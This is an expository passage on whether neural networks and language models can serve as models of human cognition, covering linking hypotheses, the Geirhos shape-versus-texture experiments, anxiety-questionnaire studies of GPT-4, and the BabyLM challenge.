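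In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) argue that neural networks can handle photographs and other complicated material that psychologists have to simplify for their own models, and may find solutions that no psychologist has imagined. A network that outperforms people can still be a useful model of them, since psychologists have long started from a model of perfect performance and added human limits, such as a poor memory. But Ma and Peters warn against the tendency in machine learning to judge networks by accuracy alone. A network meant to explain people should also make their mistakes and learn at a similar rate.

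*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) divides testing such an explanation into four stages. Its main example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing one.

The first stage is to adapt the task. Taylor Webb and colleagues replaced the shapes with digits so that a language model could read them. In a simple example, the first row might be 5, 7, 2 and the second 7, 2, 5. If the third begins 2, 5, the missing digit is 7, because every row contains the same three digits. The adapted task has to keep what made the original informative, including the tempting wrong answers and the range of difficulty. Orr and colleagues complain that nobody gave people the written versions of Centaur's experiments, so any difference between Centaur and people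 could come from the change of format.

In the second stage, researchers choose a linking hypothesis, a rule that maps a model's output to a human measure. Shah and colleagues discuss several:

| What researchers take from the model | What it could stand for in people | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer to the question | The person's answer | Small changes in wording can change the answer |
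| Surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability of a word or answer | The time a person needs to process it | Larger models don't always predict reading times better |
| The length of its written reasoning | Response time or effort | The reasoning may not show how it reached the answer |
| The distance between two internal representations | How similar two things seem to a person | The result depends on which layer researchers use |

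The choice of linking hypothesis, which specifies which model measure to compare with which human measure, can decide the result. For example, a model might solve every digit puzzle but write longer reasoning for the harder ones. It would look unlike people if researchers compared answers, because people get more of the hard puzzles wrong, but quite human if they compared its reasoning length with people's response times. Shah and colleagues recommend trying several linking hypotheses and trusting a likeness more if it appears under all of them.

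The third stage is to compare the model with people, not just on average but especially in conditions where theories disagree. The fourth is to compare different models, or versions of one model with different training or parts removed, to find out which features the human-like pattern needs. For the digit puzzles, later researchers varied the models and how they presented the problems. Shah and colleagues argue for this stage without reporting new experiments, and consider success with a single model at most a proof of possibility.

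### The same answer for different reasons

Bowers and colleagues made a more general version of the objection to Centaur in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), before Centaur existed. They criticised claims that image networks were the best available models of human sight. These claims rested largely on how well the networks predicted people's responses or brain activity across large sets of images. Accurate predictions don't show that a network and a person use the same features of an image. In ordinary photographs, for instance, things shaped like cats are also covered in cat fur, so a network that recognises only fur could agree with a person who recognises the shape.

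In a 2019 experiment, Robert Geirhos and colleagues altered photographs so that each had the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and neural networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. When an answer matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, but a standard network called ResNet-50 chose it only 22% of the time. A high score on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this difference.

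A language model may give a human-like answer because its training data describe how people behave. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses a study in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after a prompt describing a traumatic event, such as an ambush, and fell after a relaxation exercise. A model could produce both changes by continuing the text in a likely way, because its training data contain many descriptions of trauma and relaxation. Researchers who use rats to study depression don't have this problem, because a rat that stops trying to escape electric shocks has not learned to do so from descriptions of learned helplessness.

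Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced a similar state in one. None ruled out the possibility that the machine was extrapolating from its training text. Three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, all inconclusively. Schulz and Scheuber suggest that the result of trying a treatment on a language model is best read as the model's forecast of how patients will respond, which could be useful only if people check it against real patients.

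### What controlled comparisons can add

Psychologists can learn from networks by changing how they train them. After finding that a network relied more on texture than on shape, Geirhos and colleagues trained another of the same kind on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture an unreliable clue. The new network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The first network's preference for texture therefore came largely from its training images, and its architecture didn't force it to ignore shape. This suggests that a visual system's experience can determine which features it relies on, though it doesn't prove that the second network sees shapes as people do.

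In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. If a model learns a rule of grammar from that much text, the rule can be learned without any knowledge of grammar beyond what the model started with. Children might still learn it differently, but the result would weaken the argument that they must be born knowing it.

Schulz and Scheuber recommend experiments in which no text describes the expected state. For example, a researcher could give an agent tools that fail whatever it does, then check whether it still tries to use them once they work again. Comparing it with an identical copy whose tools had always worked would show whether the failures caused any change in behavior. To learn which human process that change resembles, if any, the researcher would still need to test a case where rival theories predict different results.

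Psychologists who borrow these methods also adopt machine learning's standard of success, accurate prediction of new data, but they disagree about how much weight to give it. Yarkoni and Westfall would make prediction the main goal in much of psychology, and expect better explanations to follow in the long run. Oh and Gobet use it to find where existing theories fall short. Shah and colleagues think an explanation must predict well, but don't consider that sufficient. Orr and colleagues think accurate prediction can't lead to a theory of the mind without a mechanism.
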